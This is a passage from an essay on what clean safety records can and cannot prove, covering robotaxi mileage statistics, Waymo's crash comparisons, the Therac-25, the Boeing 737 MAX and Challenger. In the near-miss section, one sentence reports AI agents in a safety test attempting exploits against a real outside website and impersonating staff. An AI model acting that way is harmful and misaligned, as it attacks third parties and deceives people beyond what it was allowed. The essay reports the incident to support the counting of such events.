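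A fleet that has one death can still pass the test, but it has to drive more miles. The chance of one death or none in n miles at a rate of p per mile is about e^(−np) × (1 + np). Setting this equal to 5% gives np = 4.74 instead of 3, so the fleet would need about 435 million miles. With two deaths, it would need about 578 million.

These distances show only that the fleet is not worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that showing it is modestly better takes much more driving. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. If it were only 5% better, it would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

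More frequent events need far fewer miles:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% lower than human drivers' (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

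Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the assumption that the human rate is fixed and exactly known. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting their cars on sale.

Proving a small improvement takes billions of miles, but proving a large one takes far fewer. If a fleet cut deaths by 80%, an exact version of the calculation gives it an 87% chance of proving, after 578 million miles, that its rate was below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is a lot of driving for a test programme, but not for a commercial service with thousands of cars. The objection about timing is harder to answer, because a company can build up such a record only by exposing the public to the cars first.

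### Very low failure rates

For some systems, even a large commercial fleet would take too long to build up the necessary record. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets the US limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years to log that many.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this problem for software in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in separate work that year. Engineers call such requirements "ultra-high reliability", meaning that the required failure rate is too low to confirm by any feasible amount of testing alone.

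Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that, if the clean record is the only evidence, a system that has run without failure for some period has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing.

Suppose an engineer knows nothing about the failure rate p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n clean uses is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of 2n clean uses is 1/(2n + 1). The chance that a system with n clean uses will have another n is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to a half when n is large. To be 95% sure of one more clean year, the engineer would need to have already seen 19 clean years.

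The result depends on what the engineer assumes about p before seeing the record. Treating all values of p as equally likely means expecting a new system to fail half the time, which is unrealistic for a system built by a competent team. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and puts the chance of a second clean period at about 71%. Neither figure is a concern for a hospital that has good independent reasons to trust its software, but a hospital relying only on five years without a failure cannot be confident of five more.

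### Starting from other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they use it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the record. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then shift probability toward the rates that make the results more likely.

The first step is the weak point because hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. When a test produces no failures, arbitrary details of the chosen probabilities may determine the result. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues address this with a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. The method then uses whichever complete set of probabilities consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

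In their example, a company aims to build cars that are 100 times safer than human drivers, and is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. It wants to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. TheSafer car would have a 99% chance of killing nobody over 69 million miles, and the worse car a 47% chance. If nobody is killed in the test, the probability that the company has built the safer car rises to (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%.

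The company therefore needs 69 million clean miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If it had been only 10% confident at the start, it would need 476 million.

The company needs fewer miles because it starts at 90% confidence, and the driving only raises that to 95%. A company that started at 95% would not have to drive at all. A regulator who accepts this kind of argument should therefore examine the grounds for the initial confidence more closely than the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on simulation, the record of similar systems, and a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

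Good grounds are harder to find for the machine-learning parts of a car. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a classifier will mislabel an input in actual use. It combines how frequently each kind of input occurs with how easily small changes to it cause a wrong label. This kind of estimate covers one component, so an engineer still has to work out how that component's errors would affect the whole vehicle.

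If the same company's cars kill one person during the test, the conservative method requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the ordinary calculation. The least favourable assumption is now that a car which meets the goal is practically perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone in a test of realistic length, so a single death is strong evidence that the company has built a car that misses the goal. This assumption seems too harsh if the company had no reason to think its cars were that close to perfect, but it stops a company from using a strong initial belief to explain away a death.

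### The robotaxi record

The best case for relying on a track record comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

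Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows of this table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
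| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Three is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about nine, would be 85% below the human figure. Injuries are common enough that 161 million miles would be enough to detect an improvement of only 20%, according to Kalra and Paddock's table, and Waymo passed that distance some time ago.

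Koopman and Widen worry that driverless cars could make roads safer overall but more dangerous for people on foot. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists show that Waymo's cars have made roads safer for people on foot too, at least as measured by injuries. Waymo reports that an earlier peer-reviewed analysis by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, also found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

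All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the rides, although it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the same conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS is a research body funded by American insurers.

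Their main problem was that Waymo has to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 68% (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

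Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the police were involved in 68% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues classed as reportable, compared with 16% of the rest. This suggests that their classification was roughly right and, if anything, unfavourable to the robotaxis.

The narrower results are much less certain because they rest on fewer crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only three such crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Two or three crashes are too few to establish whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than human drivers in these cases.

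### Disputes over the human baseline

A track record of this kind is only as informative as the human crash rate it is compared with. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison. They might count only crashes for which their car was mostly to blame, or compare their car's record in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones.

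Waymo avoids the first of these. It counts every crash in which its car, moving or stopped, made contact with another party, regardless of fault. Counting only the crashes it caused would favour it further. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was definitely the main contributor to only 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly to another 5. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 more recent crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

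The second is harder to avoid. In San Francisco, two defensible methods produce human benchmarks that differ by a factor of about five. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive and crashes are more common. IIHS used police reports from the whole urban area without adjustment.

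The size of Waymo's advantage therefore remains uncertain, but it clearly has one. The comparison least favorable to Waymo sets its own San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against the IIHS figure for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 47% lower, even though it includes minor injuries that the IIHS figure leaves out.

Other critics think the average human driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS results under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". If excluding drunk, distracted and reckless drivers halved the human rate of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 64%, which is still large. The age of human-driven cars seems to matter less. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

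Empty cars may account for part of the difference. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply because it means the cars were also avoiding violent collisions.

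Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Waymo agrees that its figures do not determine what is safe enough, and says it decides this separately, before release.

### What the record shows about deaths

Much less is certain about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same cities would have had only about 1.1 on average over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

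Waymo has since driven more than five times as far, almost reaching Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a fleet with no deaths. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robot incidents, reports that on 19 January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a man was killed. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes another death, in Dallas that August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

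The Waymo in San Francisco could hardly have done anything to prevent that death. The death still belongs in the comparison, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which somebody else hit a blameless driver.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. Its "serious injury or death" category includes roughly three crashes, so no more than about three can have been fatal, unless some are missing because Waymo could not get the police report. At the human rate found by IIHS, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. Zero or one would be significantly fewer at the 95% level. Two would fall just short of significance, and three could easily be luck.

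The choice of baseline could determine whether Waymo passes. With one fatal crash and one death, it would pass against the IIHS rate, which counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on city streets, but fail against the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, under which one death requires 435 million miles.

Waymo probably does prevent deaths. It has so many fewer serious crashes than human drivers that its death rate could match theirs only if an unusually large share of its serious crashes were fatal. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both findings are reasons to expect a lower death rate than human drivers', and they play the same role as the initial belief that shortens an engineer's test in conservative Bayesian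 inference. More driving will show whether that expectation is right. Waymo probably drove over 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI reviewed, and at that pace it would pass 578 million before the middle of 2028.

Few AI developers have nearly this much exposure. A new robotaxi company that had driven a million miles without killing anyone could truthfully advertise a perfect record. By the rule of three, that record would exclude only death rates above 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate. Doubling the distance without a death would halve that limit, so anyone who cites a clean record should say how many miles, patients or uses it covers.

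## When a good past record stops applying

Waymo's 271 million miles are a reason to trust its cars next year only if next year resembles the past. Anyone who predicts from a clean record makes four assumptions: that the system has not changed, that people will use it in the same way, that somebody recorded the failures, and that the harm is frequent enough that a dangerous system would already have caused it. The rule of three gives the frequency a harm must have for a clean record to rule it out, but the calculation is only valid if the other three assumptions hold.

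### A radiation machine that inherited its software

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson traces part of the problem to software that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Those machines were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience. They kept their hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that stop the beam if something is out of position. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of the interlocks with software checks.

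The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times stronger than electron mode, because a metal filter absorbed much of it. If the turntable that carried the filter was in the wrong position, the patient got the beam at nearly full strength.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron, and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads but received 16,500 to 25,000, according to later simulations, and he died five months after the treatment.

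The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only accident rates above about 1 in 170 patients. Leveson reports that the software had "worked tens of thousands of times" before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents. Suppose the error puts a machine in a dangerous state once in 20,000 treatments, and interlocks stop the beam 999 times out of 1,000. The Therac-20 then overdoses a patient once in 20 million treatments. Without interlocks, the same software does so once in 20,000. A million treatments on the Therac-20 without an injury would be good evidence that the software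 and interlocks are safe together, but almost no evidence that the software is safe alone.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, partly on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

Leveson and Turner (1993) conclude in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that safety belongs to the system in which software runs, and that rewriting software may often be safer than reusing it. Rewriting also carries risk, because new code brings new errors and has no record. AECL's worse mistake was to remove the interlocks because of a record that the interlocks had helped to produce. A hospital would make the same mistake if it dismissed its pharmacist because few patients had been hurt while the dose checker was in use. Leveson's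 retrospective thirty years later, *The Therac-25*, reports that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

### AI models that change every few months

AI developers may change their systems several times a year, whereas AECL changed its system once, between one product and the next. Raji and Dobbe describe how Tesla trains new models on data from its customers' cars, then sends the update to the whole fleet at once. An update can change a model's behavior substantially. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, guessed far less often than its predecessor when it did not know an answer. A hospital could not have predicted this improvement from its record with the old model, and the next update could make the model worse.

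A strict regulator might restart the count of miles at every software update. Waymo has been driving about 14 million miles a month. If it updated its software monthly, no version would ever pass, because even a month without a death could show only that the version's death rate was below about 21 per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the human rate.

Restarting the count after every update discards too much evidence. Many updates leave most of a system's behaviour unchanged, and a developer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations to find out what has changed. A run of good releases is also evidence about how carefully the developer works. If a company has released 20 versions and none has turned out to be dangerous, we can treat each release as one trial and be 95% confident that the chance of a dangerous release is below 14%. That is a much weaker claim than one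 might expect from the combined clean miles of 20 versions, and it assumes that the next release changes the system no more than the earlier ones did.

### A tanker's software on an airliner

A system can also stay much the same while its use changes. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which then crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019, killing 157.

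Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing had offered regulators the software's successful performance on a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, as sufficient evidence. The documents support a weaker claim. Gates, in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*, describes slides from December 2018 in which Boeing argued to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS had not been "new and novel" on the MAX, because Boeing had already put a similar system on a tanker based on its 767. That mattered because the FAA has to be closely involved in testing anything new and novel.

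The KC-46 had no service record when the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. The Air Force did not accept its first one until January 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *KC-46A Tanker Modernization (KC-46A)* (2019). Italy and Japan did fly an older tanker with MCAS, but Trimble (2019) reports in *Boeing’s 767 Tankers Also Use Augmented Pitch System* that those tankers used it to correct the aircraft's trim during refuelling. On the MAX, MCAS was meant to improve handling close to a stall.

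The design differed as well, as the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* sets out:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | at least two | one at a time |
| Movement of the stabiliser | once per activation | repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | limited, so easier to counteract | up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement |
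| How pilots stop it | pull back on the stick | carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

Even decades of safe tanker flights would therefore have been poor evidence that the MAX was safe. The MAX's MCAS relied on one sensor, so a single fault could set it off, and it could then act again each time the pilots corrected it. It did so 27 times on the Lion Air flight. When asked after the second crash why the airliner had lacked the tanker's second sensor, Boeing replied that the two systems shared little besides the acronym.

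Boeing's evidence from the MAX itself also went out of date. In March 2016, the company extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the system's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had already analysed how MCAS might combine with other failures, and decided the change did not require a new analysis.

FAA engineers wanted changes to protect the 737 MAX's rudder cables from flying engine parts. Boeing argued that the previous 737's engine had an "excellent" record and that the company expected the new engine to do as well, according to HeraldNet's *New safety issues raised on Boeing 737 Max and 787 Dreamliner*. Two leaders of the House committee called this "nonsensical". That is a little harsh, since an older engine's record is a reasonable starting point for estimating how its successor will perform. But it can't replace the new engine's own record, and it is a weak reason to leave the cables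 unprotected.

People can make the same mistake with general-purpose AI models because one model can be put to many uses. A chatbot that has answered doctors' questions for two years without causing harm has no record as an agent that orders drugs.

### What incident databases count

A record can also be clean because nobody recorded the failures. After the first Tyler overdose, the hospital's physicist asked AECL about other cases and, by his account, was told the company knew of none. Three patients elsewhere had already received overdoses, and Leveson thinks AECL must have known of at least two. Leveson and Turner add that nobody acknowledged two of the three as machine malfunctions until investigators understood later accidents. The physicist found nothing wrong with the machine and put it back into service.

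Public databases are meant to prevent this for AI. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report for editors to review. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,828. The OECD runs a larger, automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. At the start of December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,629 in mid-September.

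Both collections depend heavily on public reports, so they miss harms that nobody publicises. If a dose checker fails to flag an overdose and a patient dies, the hospital may record a prescribing error and never mention the program. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program may not know that one was involved. Companies also have little reason to publicise their failures unless the law requires it.

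The OECD's monitor also counts too much. Its entries include hazards, such as the funding of AI-enabled weapons, that have not yet hurt anyone. One recent entry was a warning that advanced AI might cause asset prices to collapse. The monitor's software labelled a story about an AI model replacing most of a company's programmers as an incident, even though it also described the story as unverified and anonymous.

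A rising incident count is therefore hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident IDs between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July 2026. But some of the later batch came from editors working through older news, including a cluster of cases from Kosovo and a number involving autonomous vehicles (Atherton, 2026). Reports can also increase because more people are using AI. If three times as many people use AI and twice as many are harmed, each user's risk has fallen by a third, although total harm has doubled.

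The OECD tries to adjust for growth by comparing incidents with all AI news. Its website says that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, while a conference presentation on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reports a stable rate. Neither figure is a rate of harm, because both compare incidents with how much journalists write about AI, not how much people use it. If harms doubled while AI news quadrupled, the share would halve. Journalists' interests also shift. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained coverage relative to others. The databases are most useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong. Estimating how often they go wrong would also require a count of uses, like Waymo's count of miles.

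### Near misses

Near misses usually happen more often than accidents, so they can reveal a danger earlier. In the hospital where the pharmacist catches four dangerous doses a year and misses one, an overdose kills a patient about once in 50 years, so the pharmacist catches about 200 dangerous doses for every death.

Suppose an update doubles the number of dangerous doses that the program passes. The hospital might take decades to detect this from deaths alone. But the pharmacist would catch about eight doses in the first year instead of four, and a count of eight or more would have only a 5% chance if nothing had changed. The hospital would still need to check whether the pharmacist had become more careful, which would also raise the count.

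In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing repeatedly cited this result in internal documents but never passed it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same fault occurred on the same aircraft, but the crew recovered, so an airline that counted only crashes would have recorded the flight as a success.

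People can also get so many warnings that they stop taking them seriously. A therapist at one Therac-25 clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most malfunctions had nothing to do with patients' safety, and the operator in one accident testified that she no longer gave them much attention. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar process before the Challenger disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people come to accept a fault as normal because nothing bad has followed from it yet, and grow more confident after each near miss when they should investigate it.

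### "AI has caused no catastrophe so far"

For the most severe harms, there may be no accidents to count. Some people argue that because AI has caused no catastrophe, such as an event that kills thousands of people, the danger must be small. The best version of this argument is that people have predicted disaster from AI for years, and none has come even though models have become far more capable. A theory should lose credibility when its predictions keep failing. If its supporters won't count the years without a disaster against it, no evidence could change their minds.

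The argument is right that quiet years are evidence of lower risk. Suppose one person in 2019 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% a year and another put it at 1%. The probability of seven quiet years is 21% under the first estimate and 93% under the second. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the first only an 18% chance.

But the same years hardly distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.1%. At either level, probably nothing would have happened, so a person who had been undecided between the two would still be close to 50–50. At 95% confidence, seven quiet years rule out only risks above about 35% a year. No record of AI use could come close to showing that the risk meets a limit like HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years for major industrial accidents.

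Measuring the record in billions of uses rather than seven years gives a very low limit on the risk per use, but there will be a great many future uses too. If a trillion uses have passed without a catastrophe, then by the rule of three, the risk per use could still be as high as 3 in a trillion. At that risk, another trillion uses would cause three catastrophes on average.

As an AI system is used more, its past record covers a smaller share of its total use. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 workshop paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, points out that total harm grows with scale unless the chance of an incident falls. If use doubles every year, next year will contain about as much use as all previous years together. By Littlewood and Strigini's result, a clean record alone would then justify only about 50% confidence in getting through that year without a catastrophe.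 Most people have other evidence about AI, so the true odds may be far better, but any greater confidence has to come from that other evidence.

Growing capability is a stronger objection, because the past record comes from less capable models. A model that cannot break into a company's network will never do so, however long people use it, so its clean record is no evidence about a successor that can complete a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If developers added safeguards because of the warnings, the clean record is also evidence only about AI with those safeguards, much as the Therac-20's record was evidence only about software with interlocks.

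This reply also has a limit, because somebody who says before every release that the next model will be the dangerous one can explain away any amount of good news. People who warn of catastrophe should therefore say which abilities they think would make it likely, and what they would expect to see first. If models gain those abilities and nothing happens, the prediction has failed.

Another reason Kroll and colleagues reject apocalyptic scenarios is that these scenarios concern hypothetical inventions and distract from specific systems in use. Yet their own account of past disasters shows why somebody has to think about accidents that have not happened. Some people working on the Space Shuttle knew about the danger that destroyed Challenger, even though 24 flights had passed without the disaster. Challenger does not show that warnings are usually right, because people don't tend to write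 books about the many warnings that came to nothing.

Near misses are better evidence than either side's predictions. According to the AI Incident Database, in late October 2026 AI agents in a safety test run by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits against the real website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that agents can act on outside targets during a test. People can now count how often that happens as models improve.

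### What a single incident shows

One accident, on the other hand, does not prove that a system is too dangerous, because even a very safe system will hurt somebody if enough people use it. If 60 hospitals that each treat 10,000 patients a year use a dose checker that exactly meets the limit of one death per 200,000 patients, it will cause three deaths in an average year. A single death therefore does not show that the checker has broken the limit.

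A single event also gives little information about a rate. If a system harms one person in its first million uses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. The timing of the event adds some information. A death among a hospital's first 100 patients would be much more alarming than a later one, because a program that met the limit would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a death that early.

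Investigators can learn more from the cause of an accident than from the number of accidents. The Lion Air crash showed that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and that a crew might not respond as Boeing had assumed. Using the crash to estimate the risk, the FAA projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years without a fix, as Good Morning America reported. Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, adds that the FAA assumed 99 crews in 100 would react successfully within ten seconds. If only 90 in 100 did, the projection would be ten times as high. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The first crash was enough to justify grounding the aircraft because of what it revealed about the design.

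How quickly to suspend a system after an accident also depends on what people lose without it. On 9 November 2026, a driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large vehicle and hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service until it had found the cause. The decision was easy because passengers lost little more than a bus ride. But withdrawing a radiation machine may leave cancer patients without treatment. Leveson and Turner, writing about the Therac-25 radiation machine, say that deciding when to forbid a device that also saves lives "has no simple answer".

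## How engineers and managers judge the same risk

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle had flown 24 times before without losing a crew, and engineers and managers at NASA, the US space agency, had drawn very different conclusions from that record. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

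### Where the two estimates came from

The higher estimates drew on failures that had already happened. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer for shuttle launches, found that solid-fuel rockets, the type that helped lift the shuttle, had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or should be.

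Feynman made a similar estimate for the shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously some 16 times, 13 in the first half of that time and 3 in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

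Engineers also disagreed with each other. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the risk of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer advising NASA thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers were closer to NASA's managers than to the independent engineer, so job title does not fully explain the gap.

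### What 24 flights could show

By the rule of three, 24 clean flights ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8. The exact limit on the risk per flight, p, is slightly lower:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

At 95% confidence, the record was compatible with a risk of up to 11.7% per flight, far above both the engineers' and the managers' estimates.

| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
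|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 5% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 0.025% |

The shuttle's 24 successful flights were likely whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally plausible should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after those flights. Ruling out the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would have taken 299 successful flights in a row, or 33 years at the 1985 rate of nine a year.

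The loss of Challenger was much more informative. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. After the loss, the same person should have been about 99.9% sure that the engineers' figure was better than the managers'. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two, or about 1 in 68 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

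### How damage became a safety margin

NASA could learn more without waiting for a disaster, because it recovered the shuttle's two booster rockets from the sea after nearly every flight and could inspect them. Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas in. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both organisations responded when gas did reach them.

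| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, a joint opens when it should close | Thiokol's engineers doubt that it matters; a NASA engineer calls leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | Gas has eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Managers leave this out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | The second ring may not seal if the first one fails | NASA stops classifying the second ring as a backup, then waives its rule requiring one |
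| February 1984 | Gas damages rings in two more joints | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches; a test ring with 0.095 inches missing still seals; flights continue |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas gets past the first ring in two joints between segments | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring has lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second has lost 0.032 | NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposes a "launch constraint", then waives it for every later flight |

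Officials justified further flights with a safety margin of only about 6%, the difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inches. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Feynman found that officials also claimed "a safety factor of three" because erosion on one flight had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a test ring fail.

NASA managers said the space shuttle's O-rings had a safety factor of three because the erosion was only a third as deep as it would take to make a ring fail. This reversed the meaning of the term. A bridge has a safety factor of three if it is designed to carry three times its expected load, which allows for heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, Feynman wrote, the bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were likewise not designed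 to erode, so any erosion meant that the engineers had misunderstood the conditions in the joint. They had no good reason to rule out three times as much damage on the next flight.

Thiokol's worst-case calculation could not fill that gap. It relied partly on a curve fitted to test results, some of which were twice as high as the curve. It also assumed that the first ring sealed. When the first ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal, gas flowed past it for longer and eroded it by nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have made NASA doubt its analysis of the other joints too.

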